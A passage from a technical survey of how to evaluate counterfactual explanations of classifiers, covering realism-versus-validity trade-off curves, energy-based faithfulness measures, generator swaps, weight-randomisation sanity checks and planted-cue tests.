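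*Counter-DECEIVR* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2026) used such curves to compare explanations of deepfake detectors, which classify faces as real or manipulated. The method alters a manipulated face until the detector classifies it as real. It converts the face to noise with a flow model, then regenerates it in 28 steps. Up to a chosen step τ, it steers the image back towards the original face. After τ, it uses the detector's gradient to push the image towards "real", mainly in the regions that a saliency map marks as important to the detector. The gradient therefore guides every step when τ = 0 and none when τ = 28.

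They sampled 400 manipulated faces from each of two datasets, FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, and used only the faces that the detector under test classified correctly. They varied τ for their own method and the corresponding setting for four others. They then plotted COUT, which is high when changing a few pixels is enough to change the classifier's output, against FID. Any method can raise its COUT by editing more aggressively, but this worsens its FID, so they preferred the method with the higher COUT at equal FID.

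By this standard their own curve was the best across the plotted range, although DISC, which fits a separate network to every query, came close at low FID in one comparison. They also reported the point with the highest COUT on each curve among those with an FID between 10 and 30. The table gives COUT, with FID in brackets:

| Dataset and detector | DISC | ACE | Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | Counter-DECEIVR |
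|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++, EfficientNet | 0.189 (14.3) | −0.095 (28.0) | 0.437 (18.7) | 0.815 (18.7) |
| FaceForensics++, Swin V2 | not run | −0.089 (18.8) | 0.729 (19.4) | 0.754 (20.8) |
| Celeb-DF, EfficientNet | 0.457 (12.5) | −0.105 (21.0) | 0.298 (27.5) | 0.607 (20.4) |
| Celeb-DF, Swin V2 | not run | 0.185 (12.6) | 0.802 (27.4) | 0.990 (22.9) |

The fourth competitor, DiME, is missing because its FID never fell below 50. The result is clearest in the first row, where Counter-DECEIVR and Stable Diffusion have almost the same FID but COUTs of 0.815 and 0.437. Their flip rates barely differ, at 99.8% and 98.3%, and DISC flipped every decision with a COUT of only 0.189. The second row is close to a tie, because Counter-DECEIVR has a slightly higher COUT but a slightly worse FID. The range from 10 to 30 is wide, so some rows compare methods at quite different FIDs.

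Ntrougkas and colleagues measured FID against the queries, which are manipulated faces. The curves therefore show how far the images moved from the queries, not whether they resemble real faces. They recognise part of this problem when they say the best FID is neither zero nor very large. To plot the two requirements against each other, an evaluator would need the FID to real, unmanipulated faces.

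A curve also shows which settings are simply worse than others. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The settings that nothing dominates form the Pareto front, and choosing among them means giving up some of one score for the other. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, published seven versions of a flow-matching method for changing smiles, which differ in how they apply the classifier's guidance and protect the rest of the face. Three are on the front:

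| Version | FID | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.18 | 0.65 | 99.6% |
| Guidance applied at full strength | 4.47 | 0.71 | 99.7% |
| Classifier sees the whole generated image | 9.74 | 0.73 | 99.6% |

The other four are worse than the full method on both scores, with a higher FID and a lower COUT. Among the three on the front, gaining 0.08 in COUT more than quadruples the FID, but the flip rate doesn't reflect any of these differences.

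The trade-off does not always hold between methods. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) compiled results for smiles on two sets of celebrity faces. On the high-resolution set, DiME had a better COUT than either version of ACE but a worse FID. On the other set, one version of ACE had both the best FID (1.27) and the best COUT (0.78).

### Choosing a point on the curve

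Vaeth and colleagues varied λ, the weight on the classifier in their search, while adding glasses to one celebrity's face. Extra bits per dimension is their realism score:

| λ | Distance from the query | Target-class confidence | Extra bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 96.23% | −0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 98.91% | −0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 99.92% | −0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 99.74% | −0.56 |

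Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increases confidence with no measurable increase in distance. Raising it to 0.5 adds one percentage point of confidence but increases distance by nearly a third. At 0.7, confidence is slightly lower and distance slightly greater than at 0.5. The realism score hardly changes, so the tradeoff in this sweep is between agreement and closeness rather than between agreement and data consistency. The sweep covers a single face, so the small differences may be noise.

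All four images change the classifier's decision, so a joint pass rate may not distinguish between them. But the glasses are harder to recognise at λ = 0.1. Vaeth and colleagues suggest showing users several such images with their scores and letting them choose.

*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) recommends choosing λ at the "knee" of the curve, where most of the gain in validity has been achieved and further gains require larger trade-offs. In the λ sweep, the knee is at about 0.3. Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025) made a similar choice in *DocVCE* for classifiers of scanned documents. They chose a classifier weight of 0.7 because 0.8 made the images less realistic and 0.6 sharply reduced the flip rate.

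Their method then restores patches of the original document wherever doing so leaves the classifier's answer unchanged and barely changes its confidence. For one classifier, this step cut the mean confidence from 99.8% to 93.5% and improved split FID from 9.9 to 3.6, while the flip rate stayed at 98.6%. Some of the improvement in split FID is automatic, because the restored patches are copied from real documents. Split FID also might not detect when the patches in a document don't fit together.

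Evaluators should choose the setting on one group of queries and report results on another. Otherwise, a method with many settings has more chances to look good by luck.

### What joint rates, curves and weighted sums hide

A joint pass rate does not show how badly an example fails, since an X-ray just over the distance limit counts the same as an image of static. The rate also does not show whether a generator that fails at its default setting would pass with slightly weaker edits.

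Curves like those in *Counter-DECEIVR* show the alternatives, but each point plots averages over a whole set of images, so the curves can't show whether the images that change the classifier's decision are also the realistic ones. Plotting the joint pass rate against editing strength would show both the alternatives and this overlap. The rate would probably be low for weak edits, which leave the decision unchanged, and for very strong ones, which damage the image.

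A weighted sum hides the most detail because it reduces both requirements to one number. With equal weights, a generator with 100% agreement and 40% realism scores 70%, the same as one with 70% on each. Equal weights are a common default, and *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses them. Weights are also hard to compare between papers. A larger λ favours agreement in Vaeth and colleagues' formula, but it favours closeness to the query in Sobieski and Biecek's, which minimises the classifier's score for the original class plus λ times the perceptual distance from the query.

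Some balanced settings can't win under any weights. Suppose a generator has three settings:

| Setting | Agreement | Realism | Possible joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong edits | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Medium edits | 55% | 55% | 10% to 55% |
| Weak edits | 20% | 100% | 20% |

The medium setting has a weighted score of 55% whatever the weights. The strong setting scores 60% or more if agreement has at least half the weight, and the weak setting scores 60% or more if it has less. The medium setting therefore never has the highest weighted score, although its joint pass rate could be almost three times as high as the others'.

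*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) observes that there are no clear guidelines for measuring counterfactuals beyond checking validity, and that people could make their own trade-offs between criteria. This works for criteria such as the number of features changed, but less well for agreement and data consistency, because realism cannot make up for an image's failure to change the decision. *P²CE* (2026) comes closer to a joint verdict by requiring every explanation to stay within the data distribution and reach the desired prediction. It then returns the explanations that are Pareto-optimal on the remaining objectives.

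### The minimal reporting set

In their 2023 study of diffusion counterfactuals, Väth and colleagues reviewed the available measures and recommended reporting at least four:

- Target accuracy, another name for the target-class rate.
- Oracle target accuracy, preferably from several second classifiers.
- LPIPS, a distance between the query and the example that compares a network's responses to patches of the two images and matches human perception better than pixel distances do.
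- FID, as the measure of realism.

They left out ordinary pixel distances because these correspond poorly to what people see. They also left out the share of examples that stay in the original class, which they consider mainly useful while developing a method. They did not test diversity, or how much explanations of the same query differ, because it would have taken too many resources.

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 follow the list only in part:

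| Paper | Target-class or flip rate | Second classifier | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saifullah and colleagues (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *CounterFlow* (2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues (2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ntrougkas and colleagues (2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the five uses a second classifier, the only item on the list meant to expose adversarial changes. Ntrougkas and colleagues explain that detectors rely on different evidence, so a change that works on one may not work on another. This objection is fair for an independently trained classifier, but weaker for a distilled copy of the explained classifier, such as the one Bender and colleagues use for their non-adversarial rate.

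Researchers also disagree over LPIPS. Ntrougkas and colleagues report it but consider it poorly suited to comparing methods, because it changes far more for a large, irrelevant edit than for a small, decisive one. This is less of a problem if evaluators use LPIPS only to measure closeness and use other scores to measure the effect on the classifier.

The four measures are not enough for a joint verdict, partly because Väth and colleagues computed FID against the original images. An evaluator should also report a realism score for each example, the threshold for passing, and the share of examples that meet both requirements.

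### Baselines that test the protocol

A protocol can be tested by giving it images whose faults are already known. Väth and colleagues recommend including edge cases routinely, as they did with their untrained network. Three simple baselines cover the most likely weaknesses of a joint verdict:

| Baseline | Agreement | Realism for the target class | Closeness to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged query | Fails | Should usually fail | Perfect |
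| Real image of the target class | Usually passes | Usually passes | Should fail |
| Plain adversarial attack | Passes | May pass | Nearly perfect |

**The unchanged query** should have a joint pass rate of zero, because the evaluator has already removed queries that the classifier assigns to the target class. If it ranks well overall, the protocol gives too much weight to closeness or to an FID computed against the queries. If most unchanged queries pass the realism threshold for the target class, the threshold doesn't separate the two classes. A generator may alter an image slightly just by encoding and decoding it, so the evaluator should also run the generator with guidance switched off. Ntrougkas and colleagues did this with τ = 28 and found a flip rate of 0%, so the flips at other settings came from the guided edits.

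The verdict also needs a limit on distance from the query, because a random real image of the target class will usually pass both requirements. The CIFAR-10 classifier in *CounterFlow* is 94.8% accurate. If it is equally accurate on the target class, and the realism threshold accepts 95% of real images, then 89.8% to 94.8% of random target-class photographs pass both checks. Many generators would have a lower pass rate, even though a photograph of a different animal doesn't explain anything about the query.

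The nearest real image is a harder baseline than a random one. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* includes this kind of retrieval in its comparisons. If a generator's examples are no closer to the query than the nearest real image, the evaluator might as well show users the real image.

A plain adversarial attack passes the agreement and closeness checks almost by design, so only the realism threshold can reject it. Vaeth and colleagues' results on faces and sports balls suggest that a threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another, so the evaluator should repeat this test for each dataset. If the attack's joint pass rate is close to the generator's, the evaluator should require examples to also change a second classifier's decision, then run the attack again.

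## Separating what the classifier learned from what the generator adds

A classifier can accept very different images as counterfactuals for the same query. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a small network to read MNIST's handwritten digits, which it did with more than 90% accuracy. They took a 9 that the network classified correctly and turned it into a 7 in three ways:

- Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's search, which only tries to stay close to the query, returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9.
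- A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for images that the network classifies with little uncertainty, returned what looks like an adversarial example.
- REVISE, which searches the latent codes of a separately trained autoencoder, returned an image that looks much more like a 7.

The network gave "7" a very high probability each time, so agreement can't show which image best explains it.

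A joint evaluation would rank the REVISE image highest because it is the most realistic, but the autoencoder might produce a similar 7 for a quite different classifier. The first image shows that this network's prediction can change without a recognisable 7. A user who concludes from the REVISE image that the network relies on a long horizontal stroke may be learning about the autoencoder instead.

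*LeapFactual* (2025), which presents a flow-matching method, uses two boundaries to describe the problem. The true boundary separates real 9s from real 7s, and the learned boundary is where the classifier changes its answer. The classifier labels images between the two boundaries as 7s although they are still 9s, so these images show where it is wrong. A generator that turns the query into a convincing 7 skips these images.

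### Comparing an explanation with the classifier's own samples

Altmeyer and colleagues define a counterfactual x′ for target class t as consistent with the data if it could have come from p(x | t), the distribution of real examples of that class. They define it as faithful if it could have come from pθ(x | t), the distribution that the classifier, with weights θ, has learned for that class.

Classifiers normally output probabilities for labels, not for images. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to get a distribution over images from the same network. If s(x) is the classifier's raw score, or logit, for the target class, the energy of an image is

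E(x) = −s(x)

and the learned distribution is

pθ(x | t) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

A high logit therefore means low energy and high density. Z is the constant that makes the density add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for real images, but Altmeyer and colleagues don't need it, because they only draw samples from the distribution. They use Langevin dynamics, which works as follows:

1. Start from a random input x₀.
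2. Compute ∇E(xⱼ), the gradient of the energy, which points in the direction where energy rises fastest.
3. Take a small step the other way and add random noise: xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2)·∇E(xⱼ) + ε·rⱼ, where ε sets the step size and rⱼ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps and keep the final input as one sample.
5. Start again to collect more samples.

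The gradient steps move the input towards whatever the classifier scores highly as the target class. The noise keeps every run from ending at the same peak. The score for an explanation is its average distance to the n samples x̂ᵢ:

unfaithfulness(x′) = (1/n) · Σ dist(x′, x̂ᵢ)

This measure has the same form as their implausibility score, which is the average distance to real target-class examples, but it uses samples from the classifier instead of real examples. They ran 500 steps per sample and drew ten samples for each counterfactual on the real-world datasets.

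Anyone implementing the method should use the update above, because the 2023 preprint prints E(xⱼ) where ∇E(xⱼ) should be, and the 2024 conference version repeats the omission. The energy is a single number, so the printed formula would subtract the same amount from every pixel. The omission is probably a slip, since the paper says elsewhere that sampling needs access to gradients. The preprint's appendix also omits the minus sign from the energy, which would move the samples away from the target class.

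An invented classifier with one feature, x, shows what the score measures. Real examples of the target class have values of 3, 4 and 5, and the target logit is 2x. The energy is −2x, so its gradient is −2 everywhere and each step pushes the samples upwards. If the evaluator caps x at 10, the samples all end up near 10. The classifier may separate the real classes perfectly, but it has learned only that larger values favour the target class.

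| Counterfactual | Implausibility | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| x′ = 4 | 0.67 | 6 |
| x′ = 9 | 5 | 1 |

The counterfactual at 4 looks like real data, and the one at 9 shows that the classifier's logit has no upper limit. If the logit instead peaked at 4 and the samples were at 3, 4 and 5, the counterfactual at 4 would score 0.67 on both measures.

### ECCCo and REVISE on housing data

Altmeyer and colleagues also built a method to produce faithful counterfactuals, called ECCCo (energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals). It searches for the x′ that minimises

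classification loss + λ₁ · distance to the query + λ₂ · E(x′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The first two terms are the usual ones for agreement and closeness. The third pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that the classifier scores highly for the target class. The last, Ω, penalises inputs that could reasonably have several labels. It comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to turn a classifier's output into a set of credible labels. None of the terms involves a generator. A variant called ECCCo+ restricts the search to the main directions in which the data vary, and this restriction acts as a very simple generator.

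They tested the methods on California Housing, a table of housing data, with two classifiers. Each was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. One had ordinary training. The other also learned to give real examples lower energy than samples drawn from the networks themselves, a procedure that Grathwohl and colleagues developed. Lower is better in both columns of results:

| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
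|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary ensemble | ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 |
| Ordinary ensemble | ECCCo without the energy term | 4.03 | 1.12 |
| Ordinary ensemble | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary ensemble | Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Energy-trained ensemble | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Energy-trained ensemble | ECCCo+ | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Energy-trained ensemble | ECCCo without the energy term | 1.70 | 0.99 |
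| Energy-trained ensemble | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Energy-trained ensemble | Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary ensemble, the two aims conflict. ECCCo gets 0.27 closer to the classifier's samples than REVISE does, but more than three times as far from real data. For the energy-trained ensemble, the conflict almost disappears, since the two methods are equally close to the classifier's samples and REVISE is only slightly closer to real data. One would expect this if the energy-trained ensemble's learned distribution resembles the real one, because a realistic counterfactual is then also faithful.

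Changing the classifier had a much larger effect than changing the method. It cut every method's unfaithfulness by more than half, even that of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's search, which isn't designed to produce faithful explanations. On the ordinary ensemble, even ECCCo's counterfactuals were far from the classifier's samples, and its lead over REVISE was only 7%.

The table also gives little support to the idea that a generator necessarily makes explanations less faithful. On the ordinary ensemble, REVISE scored slightly better than the generator-free search, at 3.96 against 4.04. Removing ECCCo's energy term raised its score to 4.03, so its advantage came from that term. An ordinary ensemble on Give Me Some Credit, a set of loan records, gave similar results, with scores of 3.84 for ECCCo, 4.09 for REVISE and 4.10 for the generator-free search.

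Differences in unfaithfulness on MNIST were tiny. For a simple network, ECCCo scored 0.243 and REVISE 0.248, although their implausibility scores were further apart, at 0.420 for ECCCo and 0.301 for REVISE. For LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, both methods scored 0.248 on unfaithfulness. Altmeyer and colleagues mark ECCCo's lead on the simple network as more than two standard deviations, but the variation between runs was so small that it rounds to zero. A difference of 0.005 can be consistent and still be too small to matter to anyone looking at the images. Unfaithfulness therefore hardly separates the methods on the kind of data the paper uses to motivate the measure.

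### How far to trust the measure

ECCCo minimises the energy of its counterfactuals, and the faithfulness measure scores them by their distance to low-energy samples. The measure may therefore give ECCCo an advantage even if energy is a poor guide to what the classifier relies on. Removing the energy term from ECCCo can't settle this, because ECCCo's score would drop whether the measure is sound or circular. An evaluator needs another test of faithfulness that doesn't use energy, such as one on a classifier trained to rely on a planted cue.

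A useful control is to score some of the classifier's own samples as if they were explanations. They should have very low unfaithfulness, but they could look like static, and they have no connection to the query. A low unfaithfulness score is therefore useful only if the evaluator also reports implausibility and closeness.

The energy also has a weakness. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that adding the same number to all of a classifier's logits for an input leaves its probabilities unchanged but changes the density. In a two-class problem, for example, logits of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 13 and 11, but the energy falls from about −3 to about −13. The samples change if the added number varies from input to input, but not if it is the same for every input, because then the gradient stays the same. Two classifiers could therefore give identical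 probabilities for every image and still have different samples, so the same explanation would be more faithful to one than to the other. Ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine which version a network ends up with.

Energy training constrains the logits more, but it doesn't make the density accurate. In Grathwohl and colleagues' 2019 experiments, a classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary classifier. They also tested whether its density was higher for CIFAR-10 images than for photographed house numbers, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The classifier scored 0.67, far better than the 0.05 of Glow, a flow model of the time, but its density still matched the data only roughly.

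Altmeyer and colleagues followed a common shortcut and chose the sampler's step size and noise separately. They multiplied the gradient by 1, for which the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, but they used 0.01. With small steps, noise that weak would produce samples from roughly the 20,000th power of the density, which is concentrated almost entirely near its peak. Their samples therefore probably show the inputs that the classifier scores highest rather than typical members of its distribution. In high dimensions, these can be very different.

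Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge some other limits:

- The sampling needs gradients, so the measure can't evaluate explanations of decision trees.
- The result depends on the distance. For images they used structural dissimilarity, which compares local patterns.
- Energy-based methods are sensitive to the scale of the data and to their settings, and ECCCo sometimes overshoots unless the energy has its own penalty.

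Given these problems, the measure is more useful for comparing explanations of one classifier, using the same samples and the same distance, than for certifying that an explanation is faithful.

### Training the classifier instead of adding a generator

If realistic explanations are faithful only when the classifier has learned the data well, a developer can try to improve the classifier. *Counterfactual Training*, a 2026 paper by Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, does this by generating counterfactuals during training:

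1. The system searches for a counterfactual for a training example until the classifier gives the target class enough probability.
2. Training lowers the energy of a real target-class example and raises the energy of the counterfactual.
3. Training also reuses unfinished counterfactuals with only tiny changes as adversarial examples, and teaches the classifier to keep their original label.

The second step makes the classifier favor unrealistic counterfactuals less, so later searches end closer to real data. As they do, the two energies converge and the correction shrinks.

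The experiments compared this training with ordinary training of the same simple network on nine datasets, and used ECCCo to generate the final explanations. The average distance between counterfactuals and real target-class examples fell by 59% on synthetic data arranged in circles, 11% on California Housing and 6% on MNIST. It did not change significantly on two datasets, including the Adult census table, where the many categorical features make it hard to find counterfactuals during training.

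The paper also measures realism with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with a set of real examples. It is the sum of the average similarities within each set minus twice the average similarity between the sets, so it approaches zero only when the two distributions match. Unlike an average distance, it penalises a method that always returns the same central example, because such a set lacks the variety of real data. The discrepancy fell by 63% on California Housing. On MNIST it rose by 70%, but with a standard error of 218 percentage points, so the change cannot be distinguished from zero. The similarity function is a likely cause, because at the setting used, two images 5 units apart have a similarity of about e⁻⁵⁰, and nearly all pairs of digits therefore count as completely unlike.

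Comparing the explanation methods used during training provides indirect evidence about generators. ECCCo generally worked best. REVISE often gave smaller and more variable improvements, and was more likely to make the final explanations less realistic. The paper attributes this to REVISE's dependence on its autoencoder. A counterfactual that the autoencoder has already made realistic contains less of the classifier's own error, so training has less to correct.

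Better training can also lower the flip rate, the share of counterfactuals that reach the target class. On the Adult data, it fell from 99% with the ordinary classifier to 68% with the new one, and on credit-card data it fell from 100% to 72%. The training had removed some of the easy, unrealistic solutions that the search used to find, though longer searches can raise the rate again. A developer who compared the two classifiers by flip rate alone would choose the one with less meaningful explanations.

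This evidence comes from small networks trained on tabular data and images of digits. Retraining also doesn't help an evaluator who has to explain a classifier already in use. That evaluator must instead find out how much of each explanation came from the generator.

### Swapping the generator

The generator's contribution may be increasing, because some recent methods limit the classifier's influence when the two conflict. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* discards parts of the classifier's gradient that conflict with what the diffusion model has learned about the class. Zeng and colleagues split the classifier's guidance into components and adjust only the one that conflicts with the generator's direction. This improves the images, but when a classifier relies on something odd, its guidance will often conflict with a generator trained on normal images. These methods could therefore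 weaken the evidence that an auditor most needs.

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) noted in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* that no approach yet bounded the quality of generators used to fill in missing inputs. Without such a bound, the evaluator has to measure the generator's effect by experiment.

The most direct experiment is to replace the generator and keep everything else the same. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports one on time series. Its method divides a signal into named regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and estimates how much each region contributes to the classifier's output. This requires a version of the signal without that region. Older methods fill the gap with a flat line, noise or a piece of another signal, while GRAIL uses a generator to redraw the region so that the whole signal stays realistic.

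Menadjiev and colleagues measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between each region's estimated importance and the change in the classifier's output when they removed the region. They removed regions in two ways, by redrawing them realistically and by splicing in a neutral filler. They then compared three generators on 40 synthetic signals:

| Generator | Faithfulness when redrawing | Faithfulness when splicing |
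|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | −0.092 |
| Conditional autoencoder | 0.610 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 |

A Gaussian process, a statistical model that draws smooth curves through known points, is the least expressive of the three generators. Using more expressive generators raised measured faithfulness from slightly below zero to 0.439 on the splicing test and lowered it on the redrawing test, although what the classifier had learned did not change.

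Menadjiev and colleagues think the more expressive generators produce regions that resemble spliced ones, which makes the two tests more alike. They warn that a more powerful generator can therefore raise measured faithfulness while making the result less meaningful. The diffusion model's 0.430 is probably too low, because it was so slow that they averaged over 16 orderings of the regions instead of 128. They consider the rise on the splicing test more reliable.

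The full comparison has a problem similar to ECCCo's. On synthetic signals, GRAIL scored 0.872 when the test redrew regions, while all 12 competing methods scored below zero. When the test used splicing, GRAIL scored −0.184 and most competitors scored about 0.5. Each kind of method did best on the test that resembled its own way of removing evidence. The results differed less between tests on real heartbeats. GRAIL still led on redrawing, with 0.828 against 0.662 for the next best, and scored 0.374 on splicing, where the best method scored 0.517. Reporting both tests prevents a method from winning just because its designers chose the test.

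High faithfulness scores also didn't mean the generator was accurate. Menadjiev and colleagues checked how often held-out regions fell within the ranges that the Gaussian process predicted. The Gaussian process scored between 0.23 and 0.40, where 0 means perfectly calibrated uncertainty. It also fitted the synthetic signals worse than the real heartbeats, even though GRAIL scored higher on the redrawing test with the synthetic signals.

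For image counterfactuals, the evaluator can compare two or more differently designed generators, using the same classifier, queries and limit on distance. Suppose both generators shrink the heart in an X-ray, but only one also brightens the lungs. The smaller heart is then more likely to be the classifier's reason, and the brightening may come from one generator. Generators trained on the same X-rays can still share a bias. If most patients with healthy hearts in the data also have clear lungs, both generators may clear the lungs whenever they shrink the heart. Training one generator on another hospital's images would help reveal this bias.

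A more extreme comparison is with images made without any classifier. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) generates such images from two groups of scans, such as those of patients and healthy people. Its system separates the features that both groups share from those that distinguish them, then swaps only the distinguishing ones. The system uses StyleGAN2, an established GAN, and the paper reports better images than existing methods on three medical datasets.

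He and Gori present their method's independence from the classifier as an advantage, because a biased classifier can't distort the result. But their images, like CycleGAN's translations, show only how the groups differ, which makes them a good control. If an explanation looks the same as an image made without the classifier, it shows little that is specific to the classifier, even if it changes the classifier's decision.

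### Randomising the classifier's weights

An explanation of a trained classifier should change when the classifier's weights are replaced with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for heat maps. Its example is the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a gradient explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so any change in the weights changes the explanation. For deep networks, the test randomises the weights all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or one layer at a time.

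The test carries over to generated explanations with some changes:

1. Generate explanations with the trained classifier twice, using different random seeds, and measure the typical distance between the two versions.
2. Randomise all the classifier's weights and generate the explanations again, with the original seeds and the same editing strength. Repeat with several sets of random weights.
3. Compare the new images with the original explanations, including those that don't change the random classifier's decision.

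Suppose two runs with the trained classifier differ by 0.05 on some perceptual distance. If randomising the weights gives a distance of 0.06, the classifier had almost no effect on the images, whereas a distance of 0.30 would show that the images depend on it. The third step has to include failed attempts because a random classifier may never assign an image to the requested class, as happened with Väth and colleagues' untrained network.

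Without the first step, the test would favour noisy explanations. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that explanations can score well because they contain random components, which differ from run to run whatever the classifier does. The paper also warns against randomising only the layers nearest the output. In its experiment on VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, the lower layers still responded to the same parts of the image, so the explanations kept some of their original appearance. An evaluator could wrongly blame the explanation method for this.

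Passing the test is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A generator could respond strongly to the trained classifier and still add irrelevant changes to every image. The review recommends several randomisation runs, in case one set of random weights happens to give similar explanations.

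The test takes more computation with some generators. Singla and colleagues, for example, train their generator against one particular classifier. If the evaluator randomises the classifier but keeps the old generator, the generator may go on making the changes it learned for the original classifier. The images would then stay the same even if they were faithful to the original. The generator has to be retrained for each set of random weights, and *LeapFactual* describes such retraining as resource-intensive and complex. GRAIL's fast version has the same limitation because it replaces the full calculation with a network trained on a single classifier. Methods that search a fixed generator at test time, such as REVISE, only need to repeat the search.

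### Reconstructing the query without changing its class

To see how much of a counterfactual's effect comes from reconstruction alone, the evaluator runs the generator with guidance switched off. The evaluator then runs the reconstruction through the classifier and compares the output with the classifier's outputs for the query and the counterfactual.

Suppose the classifier gives an X-ray a 0.90 probability of disease. It gives the reconstruction 0.60 and the counterfactual 0.30. Half of the drop occurs during reconstruction, perhaps because the generator smoothed away fine texture. If users compare the counterfactual only with the original X-ray, they will see any smoothing and the intended edit together. Showing the reconstruction as a third image lets them see what changed at each stage.

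The first fall of 0.30 still shows that the classifier responds to something the generator lost. To investigate what that is, the evaluator can restore the lost texture to the counterfactual and check whether the probability rises again. If the probability stays at 0.60 or below, the intended edit can account for much of the change without the smoothing.

A reconstruction can be poor even if the classifier's probability barely changes. For example, the generator may remove a pacemaker that the classifier ignores, and a user might still think its absence is part of the explanation. The evaluator therefore has to look at the reconstructions as well as the scores.

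Menadjiev and colleagues build a version of this check into GRAIL. They define a residual,

ρ = f(x) − v(N)

where f(x) is the classifier's logit for the original signal and v(N) is its average logit after the generator has redrawn every region from that region's own recorded features. No region is missing, so ρ measures only what the generator failed to reproduce. They treat a large residual as a sign that the generator is producing unrealistic signals.

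The final version of GRAIL has a residual of zero on every dataset because it adds a component to each region that restores whatever the generator lost. The zero therefore doesn't show that the generator reconstructs the data perfectly, and the size of the added component's contribution is more informative. On engine sensor recordings, only 18% of the total contribution came from named features, such as a region's level or trend, when GRAIL used its default Gaussian process. With a version that draws rougher curves, the share was about half. The default was too smooth for the signal, so most of the explanation was a remainder that no user could interpret.

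### Checking without a generator

Some features can be changed directly, which avoids the problem. One of the classifiers in the GRAIL experiments detects left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, from a heartbeat recording and the patient's age and sex. Across 40 recordings, GRAIL estimated that age added 1.265 to the classifier's log-odds on average. Menadjiev and colleagues then replaced only the age with the median age of a reference group, and the log-odds changed by 1.149 on average. This check didn't require redrawing any part of the signal, so the generator can't have caused the close match.

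An image has no column for heart size, and changing it by hand would require an artist or another generator. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that generative methods explain one black box with another. They build counterfactuals from the classifier's responses to real images instead. To turn a "no tumour" brain scan into a "tumour" one, their method takes these steps:

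1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labels "tumour".
2. Look up the smallest set of pixels found to be enough for that label when a fixed value covers the rest of the scan.
3. Choose a small area of the query, and move its pixel values gradually towards the values in that set.
4. Stop when the classifier answers "tumour". If it doesn't, try a larger area.
5. Smooth the outline of the edited area, if necessary.

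They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. The method changed the classifiers' decisions and stayed closer to the original images than the generative methods did.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately give up data consistency. They argue that an auditor wants to know whether a small change unrelated to disease can produce a diagnosis, and a generator might correct such a change. But an edited patch of pixels can also be an adversarial example, so success is weak evidence of how the classifier decides on ordinary scans. The method also introduces an outside influence, because the value used to cover the other pixels in the second step can affect which set the search finds.

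An evaluator can compare this kind of edit with a generated counterfactual. If both change the same part of the scan, that part probably matters to the classifier. If a small patch elsewhere flips the decision just as easily, the generated image shows at most one of the things the classifier responds to.

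## Testing on classifiers whose reasons are known

Comparing generators and randomising weights give only indirect evidence of what a classifier relies on, because nobody knows its real reasons. An evaluator can get around this by training a classifier with a planted cue, a feature deliberately tied to the label in the training data. The test has three steps:

1. Tie the cue to the label, for example by pasting a copyright tag onto most photographs of smiling people and few of the others.
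2. Train a classifier on these photographs and confirm that the tag affects its answers.
3. Generate explanations and measure how often they add or remove the tag.

If the classifier relies mainly on the tag, explanations that change only the mouth give the wrong reason, however realistic they look.

### Confirming that the classifier uses the cue

A network may ignore a planted cue that is too faint or too weakly correlated with the label. Explanations that leave the cue unchanged are then correct, but an evaluator who skipped the second step would mark them as failures.

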